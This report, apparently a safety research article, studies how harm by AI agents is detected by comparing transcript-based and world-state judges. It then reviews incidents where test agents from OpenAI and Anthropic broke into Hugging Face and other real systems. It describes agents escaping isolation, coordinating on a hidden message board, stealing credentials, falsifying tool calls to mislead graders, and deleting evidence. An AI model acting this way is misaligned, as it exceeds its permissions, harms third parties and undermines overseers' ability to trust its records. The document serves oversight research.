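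Some victims cannot tell whether an agent was involved. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes twice losing a project and the folder that contained it. Despite the title, the user asks whether the agent or a fault in the operating system was the cause. Someone who suspected only the operating system would presumably have complained to Apple, and the case would not have entered a collection about agents.

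Published entries can also be wrong about the harm. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor. It refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Including it in a count of permanent losses would overstate the total.

Harm that nobody notices causes the largest distortion, because people cannot report what they do not know about. The 8% of cases in which the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials. That share depends on how much security researchers test and publish, so it is a poor measure of how often ordinary users miss harm.

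A simple model gives a sense of the possible error. Suppose that a share *u* of all harm goes unnoticed by its victim, that noticed harm enters the collection with probability *a*, and that unnoticed harm enters it with probability *b*, because someone else finds it. The unnoticed share among the reports is then

*v* = *ub* / (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*).

If noticed and unnoticed harm are equally likely to enter the collection, a reported share of 8% for unnoticed harm means a true share of 8%. If noticed harm is ten times as likely to enter, the true share is 47%. If it is a hundred times as likely, the true share is 90%. These ratios are hypothetical, and the real one is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would need to check a set of sessions for harm whether or not anyone had complained.

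## How much more harm is found by inspecting the environment as well?

Setia and colleagues ran this kind of check on 270 test sessions. They first established which sessions had caused harm, then tested how much of it a language model could find. Of 127 confirmed harms, the model found 60% by reading the transcripts, 78% by inspecting the world state, and 86% by at least one of the two methods.

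Most of these sessions came from tasks designed to produce harm, so the percentages measure how well each method detects harm, not how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### The same judge with different evidence

Within each test set, the researchers varied only the evidence and kept the judge model, definition of harm and reasoning setting the same. The main results come from versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model.

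The transcript judge received the user's task, the agent's tool calls and its closing message, and gave its verdict in a single reply.

The software removed the transcript before the state judge ran, so the experiment did not depend on the judge obeying an instruction to ignore it. The judge had tools that could inspect the agent's environment without changing it. It first worked out what would be true of the environment if the agent had caused harm, then looked for evidence of each possibility. It could also decline to give a verdict. A combined judge had both the transcript and the tools.

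Some of the state judge's advantage may come from working longer rather than from the additional evidence, because it could investigate for dozens of steps while the transcript judge answered at once. A fairer comparison would give the transcript judge the same number of steps to work through the transcript.

### How the researchers established true harm

Two of the test sets adapt tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which provides more than 50 simulated environments for attacking agents safely. Each task comes with a program that checks the final state for outcomes such as an unauthorised payment. Setia and colleagues kept the harms but varied how the agent brought them about, for example by changing a file's name, encoding or destination folder. They also wrote separate programs to determine whether harm had occurred.

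In the filesystem set, an agent running DeepSeek V3 had shell access and was told to do things such as copy private files, record keystrokes or damage documents. Afterwards, a program with administrator access searched the environment for the effect and reversed any encoding. It confirmed harm in 44 of 45 sessions.

In the browser set, an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash received tasks that included stealing passwords and payment cards and damaging the user's browser profile. The researchers had planted entries in the profile and on a test website, and a program checked both places for signs of theft or damage. It found harm in 22 of 75 sessions. The attack failed in another 39, and the remaining 14 were harmless controls.

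The third set, OS-Harm, is an existing benchmark of 150 recorded sessions in which an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini operates a computer. Human annotators labelled 61 of them as harmful. In 41 of these, a user deliberately misused the agent. In 12, the agent followed a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker had hidden in material the agent read. In the other eight, the agent misbehaved on its own.

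The state judge used the recorded screens and the files that had been on the machine before the agent started, because these were recordings and it could not inspect a live system. The transcript judge also received a description of the final screen, so the two kinds of evidence overlapped more here than in the other sets.

### What each judge caught

The table shows which judges caught each of the 127 harms.

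| Test set | Harms | Both judges | State judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The next table gives the recall of each method. "Either judge" means a harm counts as found if the transcript judge or the state judge flagged it.

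| Test set | Transcript judge | State judge | Either judge | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 30 of 44 (68%) | 39 (89%) | 41 (93%) | 40 (91%) |
| Browser | 5 of 22 (23%) | 21 (95%) | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) |
| OS-Harm | 41 of 61 (67%) | 39 (64%) | 47 (77%) | 42 (69%) |
| Total | 76 of 127 (60%) | 99 (78%) | 109 (86%) | 102 (80%) |

The browser set has by far the largest gap. A reader can usually tell from a shell command what it will do, but not from a click. The transcript judge missed all 12 cases of damage to the browser profile, and the state judge caught 11 of them.

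Some of the 33 harms that only the state judge found were also visible in the transcripts. In the filesystem set, where the agent typed its commands into a shell, the transcript judge often overlooked evidence in the transcripts. The experiment measures what this judge missed, and a stronger model might miss less.

The totals also depend on how the researchers defined true harm. In the filesystem and browser sets, a harm counted only if a program could find its effect in the world state, which favours the state judge. OS-Harm's annotators worked from the recorded sessions. This favours the transcript judge, which did slightly better on that set. With more sessions like those in OS-Harm, the state judge's overall lead would have been smaller.

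Each judge caught harms that the other missed, which is the main reason to use both. Their errors still overlapped. On OS-Harm, the transcript judge missed 20 of 61 harms and the state judge missed 22. If these errors had been independent, the expected number missed by both would have been

61 × (20/61) × (22/61) ≈ 7.

The actual number was 14, so harms that were hard for one judge to detect tended to be hard for the other too. This matters when researchers use such counts to estimate how much harm a study has missed altogether.

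### Why the judges missed different cases

One filesystem task had the agent copy a user's access log into a folder whose name described the contents as stolen. A variant changed only the destination folder. The transcript judge rated the variant harmless, but the state judge found the copy. Across the eight variants that changed a destination, the transcript judge was right about four and the state judge was right about all eight.

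In a browser task, the agent replaced the user's stored payment card with a decoy. This harm is harder to detect from the transcript, which recorded that the agent had saved a card but not that it had replaced one.

The state judge has difficulty with deletions. In one session the agent deleted documents, but the state judge had no earlier copy of the folder, so it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The transcript judge also missed the harm, even though the transcript contained the deletion command. The combined judge caught it.

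The state judge missed another harm because it inspected the system before the effect had appeared. The task involved a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The transcript judge also missed this harm, and the combined judge again caught it. Inspecting the system later might have helped, but no fixed delay is long enough for every effect.

Some harmful behaviour does not change the environment. OS-Harm counts an agent as unsafe if it makes clear progress on a harmful request, even if it never finishes. In one misuse task that involved attacking a database, the agent went along with the request but left the system unchanged, and the state judge missed the harm that the transcript judge caught. Eight of the ten harms found only by the transcript judge were of this kind, and three of those eight were prompt injections.

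One of the other two may not be a miss. The task was to redirect web addresses by editing a system file, and the state judge reported that the harmful entries were there before the agent started. The program that established true harm also recorded this but still counted the session as harmful. If the state judge was right, the transcript judge alone caught nine harms out of 126.

The wording of the instructions also appeared to sway the transcript judge, although the effect was not statistically significant.

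A program that inspects the world state can do worse than a model reading the transcript if it looks in the wrong place. The platform's original checks caught all 15 browser harms that followed the expected route but none of the seven that departed from it. In the filesystem set, they caught only eight of 44. Setia and colleagues chose many of these cases because the checks were unlikely to cover them, so the figures do not measure how well the checks perform on the tasks they were written for. Still, because such checks can miss harms, the state judge needed the freedom to decide where to look.

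### One judge with both sources investigated less

The judge used its tools less when it also had the transcript. Over the 150 OS-Harm sessions, the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls and the combined judge 12.6. The average number of calls that gathered evidence fell from 18.5 to 7.4, a drop far too large to be chance. In one browser session involving a payment card, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge returned a verdict of no harm.

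Setia and colleagues conclude that two separate judges are better than one with both sources, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the combined judge investigated less. They state in their abstract that the combined judge missed more harm than the state judge, but by their counts this is true only of the browser set, where the combined judge missed two harms and the state judge missed one. Over all three sets, the combined judge caught 102 harms, three more than the state judge. The combined judge may also reasonably make fewer tool calls, because it can read in the transcript some of what the state judge has to investigate.

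The two separate judges caught seven more harms, for a total of 109. Five of the seven came from OS-Harm, and one from each of the other sets. However, two judges also have two chances to flag a harm, so some of the increase may not be due to the new evidence. The researchers did not run the same judge twice to measure this effect.

### The price in false alarms and money

OS-Harm is the best of the three sets for measuring false alarms, because it has human labels and many harmless sessions. Both judges gave a verdict on 86 of the harmless sessions. The transcript judge flagged six of these and the state judge flagged 14, and 15 were flagged by at least one of them. Adding the state judge therefore raised nine more false alarms, while finding six more harms.

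That trade-off may be good in a test set where two fifths of the sessions are harmful, but it would be poor in ordinary traffic. If one session in a thousand were harmful and the same rates applied, counting every session flagged by either judge would produce about 174 false alarms per thousand sessions, and at most one real case. The transcript judge alone would produce about 70 false alarms. Somebody would have to review the flags, and adding the state judge would more than double that work. A few of the apparent false alarms could be real harms that the annotators overlooked, but the published counts don't show whether any were.

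Neither judge raised a false alarm in the harmless browser sessions, but for the state judge this is weaker evidence than it seems. It gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 sessions, usually because it kept repeating the same query. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in the other 27 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

Running the state judge on OS-Harm cost about 3.6 cents per session with the DeepSeek model and 51 cents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The combined judge cost 2.1 and 27 cents, respectively. Running the state judge on 700,000 sessions, the size of the ChatGPT sample that Williams and colleagues used, would cost roughly $25,000 with the DeepSeek model or $355,000 with GPT-4.1. These totals exclude the work of getting access to each system, which the test sets already provided.

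Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of test tasks, rather than continuously, and turning the harms it finds into fixed checks that take few resources to repeat. They also propose using disagreement between the judges as a signal. On OS-Harm, the two judges disagreed on 24 sessions, and a human reviewer could concentrate on those. The judges agreed on the other 84% of sessions, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong. When every session had to have a verdict and a flag from either judge was enough, the error rate was 20%.

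### How far the results apply

The samples are small, and each test set used only one agent model. In the filesystem and browser sets, the agent attempted each variant once. The researchers did not run the same judge twice to see whether its verdicts were stable, but they did rejudge half of OS-Harm with GPT-4.1. Each judge again found harms that the other missed (five for the state judge and seven for the transcript judge), so this pattern does not depend on one judge model.

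A larger problem is that nearly all the harmful sessions involved an agent that someone had told or tricked into misbehaving. Only eight of the 127 harms belong to OS-Harm's category for the agent's own misbehaviour. The transcript judge caught four of those eight, and the state judge caught three. In two further filesystem sessions, the instructions sounded harmless but had a harmful side effect. The transcript judge caught neither, and the state judge caught one. These numbers are too small to show how well either judge would detect accidents such as the PocketOS deletion, where nobody had asked for harm.

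### Other systems that combine two kinds of evidence

An earlier system for phones, described in *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also flags a session if either of its two components finds a problem. One component uses fixed rules to compare the details of system files before and after each step and to search on-screen text for things like passwords and card numbers. The other is a model that judges the screens and the agent's actions. The researchers tested the system on 204 recorded sessions, half of them safe and half unsafe.

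The rules and the model each caught something that the other would probably have missed. In one session, the rules caught a change to a system file that did not show on the screen. In another, the model caught the agent handling bank account information, which involved no changes to system files. The rules also flagged an agent for clearing an app's cache, although the user had asked it to.

Sun and colleagues report the results partly as F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. Flagging a session when either component objected gave an F1 of 70%, against 53% when both had to agree. But F1 can reward a system simply for flagging more. If a share *π* of sessions is unsafe, a system that flags everything has a recall of 1, a share *π* of its flags is correct, and its score is

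F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*).

Because half the sessions were unsafe, flagging every session would give an F1 of 67%. When GPT-4o judged each session in consecutive chunks, adding the rules raised F1 from 56% to 66%, still slightly below that score. Accuracy stayed at 60.8%. It follows that the rules helped catch 27 more unsafe sessions and caused 27 more false alarms. The combination did much better with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, raising accuracy from 60% to 72%. So how much a second source helps depends a good deal on which model judges the first.

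The largest test, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), ran 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in isolated project folders and labelled 6,015 of the 9,308 runs as harmful. Fixed rules identified 4,198 of these (69.8%), and a model reading the record of each run identified the other 1,817 (30.2%). The runs that only the model identified included dangerous advice and harm that built up over several steps that each looked harmless.

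The rules checked the agent's commands as well as the changes it made, so this split does not cleanly separate world state from transcript. The 30% counts only the cases the model added to those the rules found, so the model alone might have caught more. People reviewed 360 of the runs that had needed the model's judgement and agreed with the label in 350. But the total of 6,015 includes only what the rules or the model found, so it does not show how much harm both missed.

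In one of these tasks, a tool did more than its call showed. The user asked the agent to clear out one project's old files. A convenient tool took only the project's name as input, but it deleted a cache that several projects shared. DeepSeek-R1 called this tool with the correct name and destroyed other projects' files, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a slower tool that moved only the files the user had asked to clear out. The benchmark caught the harmful call because Hu and colleagues had already written a rule for that tool.

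*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared a model judge with a grading system that uses fixed rules to check tool calls and the logs of the services involved for forbidden actions. The model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the grading system found. The comparison cannot show which violations the grading system missed, because it used that system's findings as the reference.

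## What did each record show when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The designers of the test sets had listed the true harms in advance, but no such list existed for this break-in. The evidence came from OpenAI's transcripts and security alerts, Hugging Face's logs, a message board the agents had made for themselves, and files they had left on public websites. The two companies realised they were investigating the same event nine days after the break-in began.

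The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards turned off, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

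### Early warnings inside OpenAI

The first signs appeared during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet, which was forbidden. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

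On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents then used the package store so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, preserved its storage and launched a rebuilt version the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

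The transcripts of these runs went largely unexamined. OpenAI had been monitoring models' written reasoning for some time, but mainly where its own staff used agents for coding, and much less in research runs like these. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the run continued.

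### How the two companies found the connection

In the new run, agents set up another message board on 8 July and reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in from its own security telemetry, the signals that its systems send to its security software. A language model sorts these signals, and several of them together pointed to an intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) correctly described the attacker as a system of autonomous agents that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions, and did not mention the possibility that the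 agents came from a test at a leading AI developer.

OpenAI learned of the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI's agents were still active, and on 19 July they broke further into the company's own infrastructure. A security tool flagged unusual activity involving account permissions. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began shutting the tests down, but they had no indication yet of a connection with Hugging Face.

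The connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. When it contacted Hugging Face about replacing them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

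By then, OpenAI had transcripts in which hundreds of agents openly discussed the attack, but it made the connection through stolen credentials and an account name. The name accidentally identified the agents' owner to an outside party, which is the purpose of agent identifiers. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name, so it is unclear whether the conversation of 17 July could have revealed the connection three days sooner.

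### What Hugging Face reconstructed without the transcripts

A week later, on 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had run much of the attack from a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. It matched the commands in those logs with records from its own platform. The agents had encrypted much of their material, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it with GLM-5.2, an openly available language model. It had first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained attack commands.

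The resulting timeline listed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. For Hugging Face's own systems, this was better evidence than a transcript. The company could establish that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, and that they had not affected any other public models or datasets. It could also see that most of the actions had failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the command.

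However, the total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the company could not tell from its logs how many were missing. The logs also gave a poor idea of how many agents were involved. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's transcripts later showed that about 700 had taken part. Hugging Face also had to infer the motive. The five datasets appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or a related benchmark, so the company concluded that the agent had wanted to steal the answers.

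The agents also left traces in public. An independent group searched links that the agents had created with a link-shortening service and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code and data, which it published on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face told the group that it had not known about this list of links but already had the material they contained. A security firm reports in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that its monitoring catalogued 544 objects the agents left in two public repositories, covering less than nine hours of the attack. These totals cannot be added to the 17,600 actions or compared with them directly, because a stored script may never have run and one script may have caused many actions.

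The records do agree that the attack was most intense on 11 July. The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's timeline, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, shows the sharpest rise in actions that day. Traffic on the agents' message board, which was inside OpenAI's network, also peaked then.

### Testing the transcripts against the message board

OpenAI also let outsiders read the transcripts. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. It describes about 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

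At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they drew a random sample of messages from the board and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could match only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and matched a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so even a perfect reading of every transcript in it would have missed most of the attack.

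OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search for any transcript from the period that contained the board's address. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had a copy of the board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send to one another, but about 63,000 were separate messages.

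Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random messages, excluding file fragments. An AI system searched the transcripts for the exact tool call that had posted each message and found it for 93. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message or the script that sent it, but not the tool call. It could not trace the last one. From this, they estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July, and that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity.

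If the AI system's matches were right, 93 successes in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true figure of about 86% to 97%. The one untraced message is compatible with about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set.

The test also measures only activity that left a message on this board. The sample could not include an agent that took part in the attack without posting, and the search for transcripts would also have missed that agent if it had never opened the board. Some agents exchanged files or messages elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, although the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the package store, so the agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The investigators saw agents try and fail to do this before 13 July, but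 had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### Missing and falsified entries

Most of the 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended before the agent had finished acting. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after the transcript of its apparent author had stopped. Others had gaps because the agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the model's memory. The investigators estimate, using a separate method, that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

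Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a single agent that had been reset. It later found messages of its own on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The transcript no longer contained the work behind those messages, so only the board, of the investigators' two main sources, held evidence of that work.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. To match the actions to the board, the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the time and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them. The estimates were typically off by 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

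More seriously, agents had deliberately falsified a tool call in at least 96 transcripts, or a little over 7%, so that the transcript did not match what had happened on the machine. In one, a command should have printed a certain word, but the recorded result contained a different one. All the cases the investigators found were small tests that were easy to recognise.

The agents were preparing to deceive an automated grader. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a model would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI used no such grader. In the reasoning the investigators examined, agents discussed falsifying transcripts only as a way to mislead this grader, not people.

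The figure of 96 is probably too low, because the language model that scanned all the transcripts for falsification missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators discovered falsified tool calls only on their third visit, as their earlier scans for deception had missed them entirely. They also concede that a skilled enough falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. They consider this unlikely, because they would then expect to find some attempts of middling quality between the crude tests and the perfect forgery. This argument is sensible but depends on the same scans, and the investigators did not search the message board thoroughly for reports of an undetectable falsification.

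Yang, He and colleagues compared agents' reports with the recorded tool results. Falsified results make this check unreliable, because a report could match the transcript and still be wrong. Only another record, such as the contents of the disk, could expose the error.

### Did the falsified calls affect OpenAI's own logs?

OpenAI also describes agents trying to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This seems to contradict the investigators, who found falsified tool calls in transcripts OpenAI gave them. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and neither document explains the difference.

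Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as affecting a log. The two accounts agree about deleting or rewriting earlier entries, which many agents wanted to do, but Wijk and colleagues found no case of one succeeding. When a tool call is falsified, however, the log may accurately record the result the model received, even though that result is false. OpenAI could describe such a log as intact. It may also have been referring to different attempts, because its statement comes from a passage that covers cheating in training as well as in the July test.

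The statement is easiest to accept for graders, because no grader read the transcripts in this test, so the falsified calls could not have misled one. Whether it holds for monitors depends on which log they use. If they receive the same transcripts as the investigators did, they receive the false entries too, but if they use a log recorded by another part of the system, they might receive the true ones. OpenAI does not specify which log the monitors use, so the public documents cannot settle the question. The documents also do not establish what happened after 13 July, when the investigators' work ended and the agents' deepest access to OpenAI's infrastructure began.

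Both accounts agree that the agents were remarkably open about this in their written reasoning. The transcript also included the steps they took to prepare a falsification. A reader with the full reasoning could therefore tell that an agent's later tool results were unreliable, even without knowing the true results. Agents may not remain this open, since these agents seem to have assumed that the imagined grader would not read their reasoning. An agent that expected someone to read it would have a motive to be less candid.

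### The agents' reasons

Only the transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, and they change the explanation of the attack. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grader, or information about it | 97 |
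| A solution or records of earlier attempts in a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of these agents, the main reason was to learn about the grader, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Hugging Face had inferred from the stolen data that the agents wanted the answers, which was partly right. But many of them believed that their task was impossible and had already worked out the answer they were supposed to obtain. They lacked a way to convince the grader that they had obtained it properly. Hugging Face could not have learned this from any of its logs, because the agents were trying to get past a check that did not exist.

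OpenAI's figures support the part about impossible tasks. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Yet OpenAI, which had the transcripts, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate.

The reasoning also shows that agents knew they were acting without permission. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. A log of network requests would look the same whether or not the agents knew they were exceeding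 their instructions.

The quotations are stronger evidence than the percentages. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of their analysis. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private repository with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies from the model, but they are not confident that they would have caught one.

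Some conduct remains hard to interpret even with both kinds of evidence. *Swarm traces* reports, from the public traces, that agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits. In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people, and far more about getting past automated security checks. The agents may have been trying to get past those checks when they deleted evidence, or the scans may have missed agents that were trying to hide from people.

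### What the percentages apply to

The investigators found falsified tool calls in 7% of the transcripts they studied, but almost all the agents they studied had found the message board, where instructions for falsifying tool calls were circulating. The 7% is therefore not a rate for the whole test or for agents in general. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the agents they didn't study rarely falsified tool calls, the share across the whole test was far lower.

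Customer traffic differs even more from this test. The agents in the test lacked the safeguards and standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, many had impossible tasks, and some ran for days. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind this ratio, and both come from ExploitGym tasks, which few customers would ever give a model.

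## What did Anthropic's transcript reviews find, and what did they miss at first?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. When Anthropic published the report on 30 July, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

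This is some of the best evidence that transcripts are useful. The victims presumably had logs of their own systems, but nobody had spotted the intrusions in them, and without the transcript search the victims might never have learned of the intrusions.

The search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. All three incidents arose in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment left the connection open. An outside company called Irregular had built the environment, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew the connection was open.

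In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name was nearly identical to that of the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's system after its own target had shut down.

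### Transcripts that nobody had searched

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic doesn't give the size of the sample, but sampling is a poor way to find anything this rare. If reviewers draw a share *f* of the runs at random, the chance that they include at least one of the six is

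1 − (1 − *f*)^6.

That is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. A human or model reviewer would still have to recognise what had happened.

Anthropic's July search missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an evaluation organisation that was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic explained on 9 September that it had relied on an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent generally decides where to look. OpenAI's first search for relevant transcripts was also incomplete.

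The missed batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It later tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an unrelated party's machine and read one person's personal information. Even a reader with no security expertise could have seen from the eight attempts to stop that something was wrong with the run.

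Anthropic then cast a much wider net, of roughly 481 million transcripts. These included other kinds of evaluation, training tasks and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, a little under 2%. Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. (The four do not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, where the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.)

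The scan's first stage set aside 98% of the transcripts, and Claude never reviewed those for harm. The only published check on the whole scan is that it found the four known incidents. If the scan catches each such incident independently with probability *r*, it finds all four with probability *r*⁴, so a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still find these four about 6% of the time. The check is probably weaker than this suggests, because Anthropic's staff knew about the four incidents when they designed the scan and could make sure it would recognise them. The scan's result makes many undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but it can't rule out a few.

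### The same transcripts, read differently

In July, Anthropic blamed the intrusions mainly on the faulty setup. It wrote that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September it withdrew this reading, though the transcripts of the three incidents were the same ones it had read in July. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it called the behaviour misaligned.

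The transcripts were hard to interpret because capture-the-flag exercises involve attacking practice targets. Whether a command was part of the exercise or an intrusion depended on what was at the other end of the connection, and the prompt in the transcript wrongly identified it as a practice target. A reader who trusted the prompt would have concluded that the model was doing its assigned task.

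The tool results, however, suggested that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the results that Mythos 5 had received in the PyPI run, one at a time and without context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies rated 79% of them as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

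To test how much this stated belief mattered, Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. In reruns from just before the model committed to publishing the package, clearer signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, so its doubts had little effect on its actions. Only a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet clearly changed what the model did. With that statement, no rerun published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

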